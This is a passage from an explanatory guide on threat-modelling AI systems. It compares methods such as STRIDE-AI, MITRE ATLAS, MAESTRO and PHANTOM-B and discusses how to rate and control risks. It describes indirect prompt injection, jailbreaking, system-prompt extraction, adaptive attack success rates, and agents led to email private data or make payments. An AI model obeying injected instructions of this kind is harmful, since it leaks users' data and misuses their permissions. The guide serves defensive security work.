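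Language models can leak private data more directly, by repeating text they have memorised. Given the beginning of a passage, a model may continue with a real person's phone number or email address. Vassilev and colleagues report that some models revealed email addresses at rates above 8%, though the models sometimes attached information to the wrong person. Larger models memorise more, and attackers who already know part of a record can extract more of the rest.

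### Prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker. One aim is jailbreaking, which means getting around the limits on what the model will produce. AI companies assess the resulting harm in a separate kind of threat model. Another aim is to read the system prompt. With some combinations of model and dataset, a small set of fixed questions extracted more than 60% of the system prompts.

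In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in a web page, email or document that the model will read later. The user is often the victim, as with Fabrikam's weekly report. Direct and indirect injection both exploit the fact that the model receives instructions and data in a single stream of input.

Success rates depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final answer. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. The participants knew more than most real attackers would, including the conversation so far and the exact action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues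 therefore call their figures an upper bound for attacks in a single turn, rather than an estimate of how often such attacks happen. But these rates are per attempt, so an attacker who keeps trying has a higher chance of succeeding at least once, which is all they need.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured how much more often injections succeed when the attacker can revise them. On 1,024 web-browsing tasks, fixed injections succeeded against seven agents between 0.49% and 4% of the time. With up to 64 revisions, the success rate rose to about 31% against Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and 95% against Moonshot's Kimi K2. Against Sonnet 5, attackers succeeded far more often at changing the agent's answer (41%) than at making it change something in an application (8%).

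Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found a similar weakness in newer models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, they used groups of AI agents to search for injections in 100 scenarios, with up to 320 tries in each. The most robust of the seven target models, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted the attacks in 66% of scenarios, and the other six did so in 1% to 10%. Fewer than 1% of attacks reused from the human competition had succeeded against recent Gemini models.

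These results probably overstate the risk to a finished product. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences outside the Gemini models and used harmless goals, such as logging a blood-pressure reading during a tutoring task, so a model couldn't spot an attack by noticing that the action was dangerous. In a smaller test on Gemini 3.6 Flash with its outside defences on, a different attacking model succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. The scenarios and the attacker both changed, so the difference between the two sets of results doesn't measure how much the defences helped.

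An injection's chance of success can also depend on the attacker's goal. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared standard injections with ones whose goal was close to the user's task. On one benchmark, a single standard attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 0.8% of the time, while an attempt to produce a wrong result close to the right one succeeded 13.7% of the time. For Fabrikam, a comment meant to make the model report a wrong total may be more likely to work than one telling it to email the figures to a stranger. A test that checks only whether the figures were emailed would miss the wrong total.

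Attackers have started to try indirect prompt injection outside the laboratory. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

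### Misuse of an agent's permissions

How much damage an injection can do depends on what the agent is allowed to do. An attacker who has no access to a mailbox can still read it if the agent has access and will follow the attacker's text. Vassilev and colleagues call this compromising connected resources. They describe demonstrations in which a model forwarded private emails or sent a user's data to an outside web address. An injected email could also tell the agent to send copies of that email to everyone in the address book.

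Attackers may not need an unusual permission. In one of the competition scenarios, they had to get an email-sorting agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Any email assistant needs to be able to do both. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. Kurakin and colleagues note that listing, encrypting and deleting files are routine tasks that together amount to a ransomware attack. A reviewer should therefore assess the agent's permissions both individually and as a set.

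The permission to create or change agents needs its own entry in the threat model. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*, reported a warning that a single phishing link could have let an attacker create malicious agents. An agent's memory is another route of attack. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that research teams demonstrated four attacks on agents within ten days in July 2026, one of which involved memory.

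### Inputs that exhaust computing resources

Some inputs take a model much more computation to process than others of the same length. An attacker who finds them needs only an ordinary user's access to slow the service for everyone. The NIST taxonomy calls this an energy-latency attack, and researchers have demonstrated it on image and language models. Indirect prompt injection can have the same effect, since an attacker can use one sentence in a document to make the model carry out a long task before it answers.

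Attackers may try to run up the bill for a company's AI agent. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) is about these "denial-of-wallet" attacks on agents that call tools. Where a company pays for each call, an agent stuck in a loop can become very expensive while the service appears to work normally. The company may not find out until the invoice arrives, so the threat model should include the spending limit and who gets an alert when the agent reaches it.

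### Attacks in the wild and in the laboratory

Criminals have used evasion to commit fraud, and attackers have poisoned systems that keep learning from the public. Attackers have also put indirect prompt injections on live websites, though the Zscaler finding shows only that they are trying, not how often agents follow the injected instructions. The evidence for most of the other attacks comes mainly from researchers. These include backdoors planted through web text or in supplied models, model extraction, membership inference, model inversion and energy-latency attacks.

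The attacks seen in practice need little skill and no access beyond what the public already has. A team with limited time should start with them, and look first at any place where strangers' input reaches the model or its training data. For Fabrikam, which rents its model, that means the comment field.

But a lack of reported incidents is weaker evidence that an attack is rare when the attack is hard to detect. ID.me could count evasion attempts because it was checking for fraud. A backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears, and membership inference can look like ordinary use, so either could go unreported. Low success rates in old tests are also a weak reason to give a threat lower priority, given how far the rates rose once attackers could adapt.

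Some laboratory attacks should rank high because the damage would be hard to undo. A hospital can't make a diagnosis private again after someone has inferred it from a model. A developer that finds poisoned documents after training may have to retrain the model, which is very expensive for a large one. Waiting for a confirmed incident of either attack would be a mistake, because acting costs least before training starts.

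## Choosing a method for finding threats

A team that knows the main attacks on AI systems still has to work out which ones apply to its system, and where. STRIDE alone may not be enough. In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack did not expect a STRIDE analysis to find perturbation attacks, a form of evasion, unless the analysts had special training. Shostack left open whether to treat these attacks as new cases of STRIDE or to create a new list. Others have since done both, and their methods differ considerably in how much effort they take and which threats they miss.

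### Microsoft's 2019 guidance

Marshall and colleagues wrote their guidance for design reviews, where security engineers and data scientists must work together but seldom share the same skills. The reviewers start with questions about the training data, suppliers and possible harm to customers. They might ask whether the team could go back to an earlier model after finding contaminated data, or whether the model returns raw confidence scores that would help someone copy it. They then check the system against 11 threats, each listed with a description of the attack, its severity, possible controls and a parallel from ordinary security.

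The parallels give security engineers a familiar starting point. For example, when an attacker can make a classifier return a chosen answer, Marshall and colleagues compare this to remote elevation of privilege, because the attacker now controls the model. They rate the attack as critical. Some parallels are strained, and they end the one for model extraction with a question mark.

Shostack thought the heavy use of review questions implied that threat modelling happens just before launch, and suggested rewording them for a system still being designed, as in "Will you be training from user-supplied inputs?" Shostack also found very little about bias, and showed how a list of attacks can mislead without a diagram. A companion Microsoft document described an attacker who adds noise to an X-ray so that a normal scan looks abnormal, supposedly without special privileges. Shostack sketched the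 system and noticed that the attacker would need special privileges to put the altered image back into the clinical image store.

The 11 threats in the 2019 guidance do not include prompt injection, so the guidance is mostly of historical interest to anyone using a language model. Microsoft's newer *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* treats the software that assembles the prompt as a security boundary in its own right. The 2019 questions about training data are still useful to a company that trains its own models.

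### STRIDE-AI and its namesake

Mauri and Damiani, in *STRIDE-AI*, kept Microsoft's six categories but changed how an analyst reaches them. Their 2021 method goes through the system's assets one by one:

1. Choose an asset and describe its failure modes, the ways it could fail to do its job.
2. Decide which security property each failure would violate.
3. Read off the STRIDE category that matches the property.
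4. Work out with the developers what would have to happen for the threat to succeed, and draw it as an attack tree.
5. Choose a control for each branch that remains.

The first three steps give these results for four kinds of data:

| Asset | How it could fail | Properties at stake | STRIDE categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | Someone changes enough labels, or adds or deletes enough examples, to shift the model's answers | Authenticity, integrity | Spoofing, tampering |
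| Validation data | One altered example causes a false rise in error, which ends training early | Integrity, availability | Tampering, denial of service |
| Held-out test cases | Doctored cases make the model's accuracy look different from its accuracy in real use | Integrity, confidentiality, availability | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
| Inferences | The results contain little useful information | Authenticity, integrity, availability, authorisation | Spoofing, tampering, denial of service, elevation of privilege |

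The properties have familiar names, but Mauri and Damiani redefined them for machine learning. A model counts as available only if its outputs are useful and clearly different from random noise, so a model that promptly answers with nonsense fails the test. Confidentiality also covers what the model's behaviour gives away. Let f be the training set and e one record in it. Train one model on f and another on

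f − {e} + {r},

where a random record r takes the place of e. The training set is confidential if watching the first model at work reveals no more about e than watching the second. Some models can't meet this standard. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by finding the most similar stored example, carries its training data with it.

In the solar-power example, the stream of training data counts as labelled data, so the analyst has to consider spoofing and tampering. A spoofing attacker would pose as the energy company's platform to the machine-learning platform, or the other way round. The tampering tree has one branch for inserting false readings and another for changing the labels on real ones. The company signs the readings but not the labels, so the analyst can delete only the branch for false readings.

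The team then has to choose a control without much help, because Mauri and Damiani put that step outside the scope of their paper. They knew of no set of controls designed for machine-learning models. One option is to sign the labelled records too, which would protect them on the way to the machine-learning platform but not from someone inside the company's systems.

The method takes time and needs both a security expert and the developers. The solar-power system's nine assets produced 26 asset-threat pairs. The standard tables also have gaps. The row for labelled data omits confidentiality, even though confidentiality is defined in terms of a labelled training set, so an analyst relying on that row could miss membership inference. The row for raw data omits tampering, which Mauri and Damiani included when they analysed the solar company's raw data. An analyst should therefore consider all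 six categories for an asset before ruling any out.

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) uses the same name for a different method, which gives each STRIDE category one AI-specific meaning. Spoofing means impersonating a trusted model, tampering means poisoning, and repudiation means losing the records needed to trace an output to its source. Information disclosure means model inversion, denial of service means exhausting computing resources, and elevation of privilege means bypassing the model's safety training.

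The method covers a whole assessment in six phases: defining the scope, listing assets, finding threats, looking for vulnerabilities, attacking the system as a test, and reporting. A free web tool leads the assessor through the phases and keeps each one locked until the previous one is complete.

The 2026 version is easier to learn, but its categories are narrower. For example, a leaked system prompt is information disclosure but not model inversion. In the one case study, attacks on a test chatbot succeeded 80% of the time before the researchers added two controls and 15% of the time afterwards, which is evidence about the controls more than about the method. A threat model made with "STRIDE-AI" should also give the authors or year of the version used.

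### Catalogues of known attacks

An analyst can also start from attacks that other people have described. The US research organisation MITRE runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It groups techniques, such as prompt injection, by tactic, meaning the attacker's aim at each stage. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 release had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies.

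The analyst takes one attack and, for each step, looks for a vulnerability in the product that would make that step possible. If every step is possible, the attack belongs in the threat model, and testers can try to reproduce that specific sequence. But Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that the analyst has to examine the product again for each attack, and has to be able to see inside every part that might contain a vulnerability. A company that rents its model usually can't see inside all of those parts.

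ATLAS also changes quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with companies added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that MITRE now publishes updates every month. A threat model should therefore record which release it is based on. The ATLAS website has a new filter for a technique's maturity, meaning how much evidence there is of its use. "Feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in a research setting. A team short of time can use the filter to look at better-established attacks first, but hard-to-detect attacks may go unreported.

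The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes a much shorter list, the Top 10 for applications built on language models. A developer can read it in an afternoon and check a design against each item. Shostack's *PHANTOM-B* (2026) notes that some items overlap with STRIDE and with one another, since "sensitive information disclosure" and "system prompt leakage" are both cases of information disclosure. The list also has no procedure for deciding where in a system each weakness might occur, so the team still needs a diagram. Shostack considers OWASP's longer AI Exchange best suited to data scientists.

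In its 2020 architectural risk analysis, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group, divided a generic machine-learning system into nine components and listed 78 risks to them. It also selected a top ten from the 78 and separately listed ten risks to the system as a whole. A team can match its own components to the nine, then work through the risks and suggested controls for each. Unlike a list of attacks, the analysis also covers problems that arise without an attacker.

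*Threat Model Thursday*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, reviewed the analysis soon after it came out and found it valuable but awkward to use. For instance, the risks for raw data include both "data confidentiality" and "storage", and it isn't clear which entry should cover a leak from storage. Some entries are attacks, while others are consequences, such as legal trouble. The review called it more useful as an analysis than as a tool, and expected it to take a team longer than a STRIDE session. The institute has since produced a version for language models, which Shostack recommends for people who train them.

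### Methods for agents

STRIDE is harder to apply to agents because the analyst has to decide what kind of element an agent is. The security firm Bishop Fox argues that an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once, and that one process may trust an agent that another should treat as hostile. Drawing the agent's memory and running program as separate elements solves part of the problem, but the team still has to decide how much each other part of the system should trust the agent.

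MAESTRO, which Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, proposed, divides an agent system into seven layers:

1. Foundation models
2. Data operations, including retrieval stores
3. Agent frameworks, the software for building agents
4. Deployment and infrastructure
5. Evaluation and observability
6. Security and compliance, which cuts across the others
7. The agent ecosystem, where agents deal with users and with one another

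The analyst assigns each part of the system to a layer, works through that layer's list of threats, and then looks for attacks that cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure in Layer 4 and puts malicious data into a store in Layer 2. The data then poisons the next update of the model in Layer 1. An analyst who checks each component separately could easily miss this attack. The remaining steps are to assess the risks, plan controls, put them in place and keep monitoring.

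The seven lists contain about 50 threats, several of which appear more than once. Data poisoning is in Layers 1 and 2, and model extraction is in Layer 6 as well. The layers aren't trust boundaries. A company's customer records and a stranger's web page could both be in Layer 2, so a team still needs to mark who controls what. *Overview*, part of a MAESTRO playbook based on OWASP's 2025 guide to multi-agent systems, presents the method as an addition to OWASP's list of agent threats. A team takes threats from the list and uses the layers to find where they apply.

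Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, complain that developers are putting agents into production without threat models. They propose building MAESTRO into the automated pipeline that developers use to test and release software.

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) makes a smaller change by adding a seventh category to STRIDE, A, for attacks specific to agents, such as prompt injection, unsafe use of tools and tampering with the agent's context. ASTRIDE is also an automated tool that reads diagrams, but a team can use the extra category by hand. A team that already knows STRIDE needs almost no extra training to use it, and it makes sure that somebody asks about prompt injection. The drawback is that A doesn't correspond to a single security property. An injection that leaks a file and one that changes a total would both go under A,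 even though they need different controls.

### PHANTOM-B

Shostack published PHANTOM-B in July 2026 as a counterpart to STRIDE for language models. Each of its eight letters is a reminder of a problem to look for. For each language model in the diagram, an analyst asks how each problem could arise there. The table below applies PHANTOM-B to Fabrikam's weekly sales report.

| Letter | What to consider | Possible problem at Fabrikam |
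|---|---|---|
| P: prompt injection | Text that the model could follow as an instruction | A comment in a salesperson's file changes the report |
| H: hallucination | Outputs that conflict with facts, arithmetic or common sense | The report contains an invented total |
| A: anthropomorphisation | Expecting the model to behave like a person | The only safeguard for salaries is a line telling the model not to reveal them |
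| N: non-explainability | Who will need a reason for an output | A salesperson disputes a poor assessment that nobody can explain |
| T: training issues | Bad or poisoned data behind the chosen model | The supplier trained it on unchecked web pages |
| O: over-reliance | What happens to outputs without a check | The report goes to the board unread |
| M: missing security engineering | Ordinary security work that nobody did | The team never applied STRIDE to the server |
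| B: biases | Unfair or unrepresentative outputs | The report praises men and women differently for the same results |

Several of these need no attacker, so a team that used only ATLAS could overlook them. Shostack accepts that a threat may fit two STRIDE categories, because the categories are meant to help people find threats and don't have to classify them.

PHANTOM-B is only for people who call a language model, whether they run it on their own machines or rent it. They can't change the training data, but they can choose a different model. A company that trains models needs another method. Callers also need STRIDE for the rest of the system and for threats such as a runaway bill, which has no letter of its own in PHANTOM-B.

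Shostack left out controls because they change faster than threats do and other sources already cover them well. This makes the method short enough to fit on a wallet-sized card, but a team finishes with a list of problems and no suggestions for fixing them.

According to *Threat Modeling LLMs* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2026), Shostack wrote PHANTOM-B because clients wanted something quicker than the catalogues. Teams took a long time to learn the catalogues, then found threats that STRIDE already covered or that they couldn't act on. The comparison of alternatives below is from the PHANTOM-B paper. "Uniqueness" is roughly how little a method's threats overlap with those other methods would find, and SAIF is Google's Secure AI Framework.

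| Method | Best suited to | Effort to learn | Effort to use | Uniqueness | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHANTOM-B | Users of language models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| MITRE ATLAS | Users of language models | High | High | Medium | High |
| Berryville analysis for language models | Trainers of language models | High | High | High | High |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Data scientists | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
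| OWASP Top 10 | Developers | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| Google SAIF | Language-model engineers | Medium | Low | High | High |
| MAESTRO | Not evaluated | Very high | High | Not evaluated | Not evaluated |

These are Shostack's own judgements, and Shostack's firm sells training in threat modelling. The rating for MAESTRO deserves particular caution. Shostack rates the effort to learn it as "very high" because it doesn't follow the four-question framework, but that would matter less to a team that had never used those questions. The ratings for ATLAS are easier to believe because ATLAS is large and changes often.

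### Whether to start with assets

These methods differ in what a team should look at first. In a section headed "Start with assets, not attacks", Microsoft's newer guidance argues that teams tend to under-protect abstract assets, such as users' trust or the correctness of an answer, although failures there do the most lasting damage. Listing assets also makes a team decide what the system should never do, whatever the benefit.

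Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues favour focusing on assets because new attacks keep appearing, while the kinds of asset change much less. In their method, an analyst goes through the vulnerabilities in the team's threat model and records what each would let an attacker do to an asset, such as adding to the training data. When a new poisoning attack appears, the analyst only has to check whether any recorded vulnerability gives an attacker the access it requires. For bought-in parts, the analyst uses the buyer's written assumptions in place of vulnerabilities the buyer can't see.

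Shostack objects to threat models that start with assets and likely attackers. *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, gives the example of a threat model that a chatbot wrote for a small web application. Its list of "assets at risk" mixed a target (the user database) with methods of attack and their consequences. Shostack thought that developers would struggle to act on the result, and that it was hard to tell what a better threat model might have found. A diagram makes omissions easier to spot, because a reviewer can check whether the analyst considered every arrow. Starting with likely attackers has a similar weakness, because the analysis depends on how well the team can imagine them.

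In practice, the two sides differ less than this suggests. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tell teams to add assets to an existing threat model, so they assume somebody has already analysed the system. In Mauri and Damiani's method, the analyst also breaks down the architecture before choosing assets. Shostack's example shows only that a muddled asset list is unhelpful.

Still, Shostack is right that a team should draw the system before listing its assets. The team can then find most of the assets in the diagram and is less likely to confuse them with attacks. Abstract assets such as trust are the exception, because no box in the diagram represents them. Asking what the system should never do is a good way to find these.

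### One threat under three methods

Suppose Fabrikam's report writer can also retrieve passages from customers' letters. One letter contains a hidden instruction to email the sales figures to an outside address.

ATLAS lists this as indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001), an entry reproduced in MITRE D3FEND's *Indirect*. A separate entry, AML.T0093, covers the earlier step of getting the text into the company's systems. MITRE D3FEND's *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application* warns that such text may stay there for a long time and affect many users and tools. An analyst who uses both entries will examine the page where customers upload letters as well as the model.

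In MAESTRO, the letter belongs in Layer 2 as a compromised retrieval pipeline, and the unwanted email in Layer 7 as misuse of a tool. An analyst who searched the seven lists for "prompt injection" wouldn't find it, because Huang uses the term only in a later example about conversational agents.

In Mauri and Damiani's STRIDE-AI, the category depends on who supplied the letter. They define integrity as preventing unauthorised people from changing or adding to the information a model uses, so an intruder who adds a letter to the store violates integrity, which is tampering. A real customer is allowed to send letters, so does not violate integrity. But the customer has also given instructions to a model that only Fabrikam's staff should be using, which violates authorisation and is therefore elevation of privilege. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz classify indirect injection as elevation of privilege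 whoever wrote the text.

The category a team chooses can affect which control it uses. If the team classes the threat as tampering, it may protect the document store from intruders, which does nothing about a letter from a real customer. If it classes the threat as elevation of privilege, it is more likely to limit what the model can do after reading a letter, which helps whether the text came from an intruder or a customer. Whichever category the team chooses, the threat model should therefore describe the text's whole route, from the customer to the outgoing email.

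### Matching the method to the system

Most teams will need a data flow diagram and STRIDE for the ordinary parts of the system, plus one method for the AI parts. A catalogue is most useful near the end, when the team can check it for anything they missed. The pairings below are for teams that already have a diagram.

| System and team | Method to add | Main cost | What to check separately |
|---|---|---|---|
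| Product that calls a language model; no AI security specialist | PHANTOM-B | Little training or time | Controls and running costs |
| Language-model product; developers who want specific weaknesses to look for | OWASP Top 10 | Sorting out overlaps with STRIDE | Where each weakness could occur |
| Prediction model that the company trains itself; security and data staff available | Mauri and Damiani's STRIDE-AI | A separate analysis for each asset | Confidentiality of labelled data; any prompts or tools |
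| Language model that the company trains itself; experienced security team | Berryville analysis for language models | Long list to learn and work through | Threats that the product adds around the model |
| One agent with tools; team that knows STRIDE | ASTRIDE's extra category, used by hand | Very little | Which property each agent attack would violate |
| Several agents that work together; dedicated security team | MAESTRO | Slow to learn; repeated threats | Trust boundaries within each layer |
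| Many bought-in parts that the team can't inspect | Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues' asset-centred analysis | Writing down and justifying assumptions | Abstract assets, such as users' trust |
| Any system that specialists will attack as a test | MITRE ATLAS | A new analysis for each attack | Harm that needs no attacker |

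## Rating threats, choosing controls and testing them

A threat model of even a small system can list dozens of threats, and a team rarely has time to deal with all of them thoroughly. The team has to rate each one, decide what to do about it, test any control it adds, and find someone with the authority to accept the risk that remains. It should write down what result would be good enough before it rates any threats.

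### Setting the acceptance criteria first

Acceptance criteria are the conditions under which an approver will accept a risk. Ratings depend on judgement, and anyone who has already seen them can set the criteria to get the result they want. Setting the criteria before rating the threats lets a reviewer check that the criteria have not changed, though a team can still adjust a rating to meet them.

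In the chatbot case study described earlier, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz first gave indirect prompt injection a risk score of 20 out of 25 ("critical" on their scale), then lowered it to 10 ("medium") after adding two controls. Whether a medium threat is acceptable is a separate decision, and people who have just seen the score fall from 20 are likely to view 10 favourably.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks medical device makers for their acceptance criteria along with their scoring method. Its guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), advises them to consider the device's whole life, because security problems are harder to fix after sale. If a hired tester can exploit a weakness today, real attackers will probably be able to exploit it more easily in a few years. Some criteria don't need a score. For example, the FDA wants makers to design out any vulnerability on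 the US government's list of those that attackers already exploit.

### Likelihood times impact

A familiar way to rate a threat is to score its likelihood and its impact from 1 to 5 and multiply them:

risk = likelihood × impact.

In Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's version, an attack scores 1 for likelihood if it takes significant resources and no public tools exist, and 5 if automated tools let almost anyone do it. It scores 1 for impact if the loss of quality is negligible, and 5 if the result is catastrophic, such as a leak of personal data. Combined scores of 20 or more are critical, 12 to 19 high, 6 to 11 medium, and 5 or less low.

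These scores only rank threats. A 4 is worse than a 2, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, and multiplying the scores assumes something like that. Suppose threat A scores 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact, while threat B scores 4 and 3. The products are 10 and 12, so B ranks higher. But if each step in likelihood means twice as many incidents and each step in impact means ten times the harm, B happens four times as often and A does 100 times the damage per incident, so A's expected harm is 25 times B's.

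Multiplying likelihood by impact also hides rare disasters. A catastrophe with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 1 scores 5, which is "low", the same as a trivial fault that anyone can cause. It is safer to keep the two scores separate and write criteria that use both, such as requiring a tested control for every threat with an impact of 5.

The likelihood rating in the chatbot's second score is also poorly supported. It fell from 4 to 2 after attacks succeeded less often, but the scale defines likelihood by the resources and skill an attacker needs and has no rule for converting a 15% success rate into a 2. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that different analysts might give different ratings.

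### Rating how hard an attack would be

Exploitability is how easily an attacker could use a weakness, judged without estimating how often that will happen. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, has a detailed example of such a rating, which it calls attack feasibility. Carmakers also need a risk assessment for approval under UN Regulation 155. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, set out the points for each of the five factors:

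| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a day 0; a week 1; a month 4; six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Access, or "window of opportunity" | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke items 9 |

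A low total means an easy attack. A total of up to 13 gives high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The analyst then combines the feasibility rating with the impact to get a risk value from 1 to 5.

*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) compares two simulated attacks that make a car drift out of its lane. One requires confidential design data and scores 21, which means low feasibility. The other uses recorded data traffic and scores 8, which means high feasibility, yet it makes the car drift about as far. The low feasibility rating therefore depended largely on the assumption that an attacker would need the design data. Anyone who rates an attack on an AI model as difficult because the weights are secret should ask whether the attacker could succeed without them, as is often possible in evasion attacks.

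The five factors leave out detection. The lane attack that the car's monitors almost never detected and a cruder one that the best monitor flagged 99.9% of the time both got the maximum risk value of 5. The same paper proposes reducing the risk value in proportion to how much of an attack the best monitor catches, which lowers the cruder attack's value to 1.01. That reduction is too large unless an alarm also triggers something that keeps the car in its lane.

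Breier and Hou found that the ratings are also very sensitive to assumptions about the attacker. An attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a car's check on software updates can get any of the four ratings, depending on whether the attacker invents the method or copies it and how much access they have to the car. Two other approaches in the standard rate every attack that needs physical access as "very low", however weak the hardware. One of them is based only on the attacker's route and rates any attack over a network as high, so a prompt injection sent over the internet would get the top rating no matter how well the system resisted it.

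Breier and Hou recommend rating an attack as carried out by someone who copies a published method. This suits AI systems well, because anyone may be able to paste a jailbreak that took an expert weeks to write.

### Combining the steps of an attack

With an attack tree, a team can estimate the chance that an attacker reaches the goal from the chances of the separate steps. If an attacker needs both A and B, the rule is

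P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

If either will do, the rule is

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)).

If the two steps have chances of success of 0.5 and 0.2, the AND rule gives 0.1 and the OR rule gives 0.6. Both rules hold only if the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the other. If they aren't independent, the analyst has to replace P(B) in the AND rule with the chance of B given that A has happened.

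The protection that layered defences give depends on whether the same attacks get past every layer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes one layer that inspects what tools return to the model and another that blocks dangerous actions, and says that an attack would have to defeat both independently. Suppose each layer misses 10% of attacks. Together they miss 1% if their failures are unrelated, but 10% if the same attacks fool both. Testing the layers together measures the combined miss rate directly, so assessors don't have to guess how far the failures overlap.

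Results in the same document show how far off the independence assumption can be. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, and 2.05% of attempts succeeded with Anthropic's extra detectors on. If all attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the attacker would have been expected to succeed at least once in about 39 scenarios. It did so in only 18, because its successes were concentrated in the weaker scenarios. The assumption would have overstated the risk in this case, but it understates the risk when two layers share a weakness.

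A team that can describe how the steps depend on one another can use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the chance of each event depends on the events that lead to it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses one to model AI-assisted cyberattacks.

A team that has only ratings can't use these formulas. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) offers an alternative, which is to rate each route by its hardest step. The analyst can then use the easiest route's rating for the whole threat, as ISO/SAE 21434 suggests. This method is quick and doesn't require anyone to invent probabilities, but it misses the added difficulty of a route with several hard steps and the added exposure of a goal with several easy routes.

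The team should block the easiest route of attack first. Breier and Hou give the example of a secret key that a specialist could extract by measuring a chip's power use, but that anyone could read through a debugging port left open. The team should close the port and then rate the threat again, because the specialist's attack may now be the easiest left.

### Whether to estimate probabilities at all

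The FDA argues that nobody can calculate the likelihood of a security incident from historical data or modelling. Some failures are deliberate, and these are hard to predict because an attacker, unlike a worn part, may adapt when engineers strengthen another part of the system. The FDA therefore tells device makers to assess exploitability instead. Before a device goes on sale, makers can assume the worst case and add controls to match, or justify a milder rating that will hold for the device's whole life.

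The data on attacks are poor. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that many organisations don't publish details of breaches, and that attackers don't report their attempts. Attacks can also spread between connected systems, so incidents at different companies aren't independent evidence.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue that numerical risk estimates are still worth having. With numbers, people can compare AI with other dangers, and a regulator can enforce a limit. US aviation rules, for instance, require that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. Analysts can also learn from a numerical forecast that turns out to be wrong. If they predict ten times the damage and no increase appears, they can go back and find the mistake, whereas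 a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to disprove.

Murray and colleagues calculate risk for a chain of events as

risk = frequency of attempts × probability that the whole chain succeeds × harm.

Experts give a best guess and a range for each quantity. A computer then draws values from those ranges many times to produce a spread of possible results. Murray and colleagues accept that data on actual harm from AI are too scarce to check most such models properly.

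The two positions are easier to reconcile if the probability of a successful attack is split into how often attackers try and how often an attempt succeeds. The FDA's objection is strongest against estimates of how often attackers try, because that depends on what they decide to do. A team can partly measure how often attempts succeed by attacking its own system. The team should report that measurement separately, because multiplying a measured 2% success rate by a guess about next year's attackers produces a figure that is mostly guesswork.

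For a single product, exploitability is usually enough to choose controls. Numerical estimates are more useful when the approver has a numerical limit or has to compare very different harms. If the experts' estimates range from far below the limit to far above it, the approver learns that the evidence isn't enough to tell whether the risk is within the limit.

### Choosing a response and who may accept a risk

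A team can remove a threat, reduce it, transfer it or accept it. These choices correspond to avoid, reduce, share and retain in ISO/SAE 21434. If a comment could make Fabrikam's report writer email the sales figures to a stranger, Fabrikam could remove that threat by taking away the model's email tool. It could reduce the threat of wrong totals by having ordinary software check them. A contract could make the supplier pay for a leak of Fabrikam's prompts, but this would transfer only the cost, and the competitor would still have the figures.

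A team that decides to reduce a threat to a language model should prefer controls that don't depend on the model's own judgement. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes nine set-ups that faced more than 20,000 attacks from an automated attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. When ordinary code checked the answers before users saw them, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. However, the attacker was trying to extract secrets placed in the system, which code can recognise much more easily than a misleading summary.

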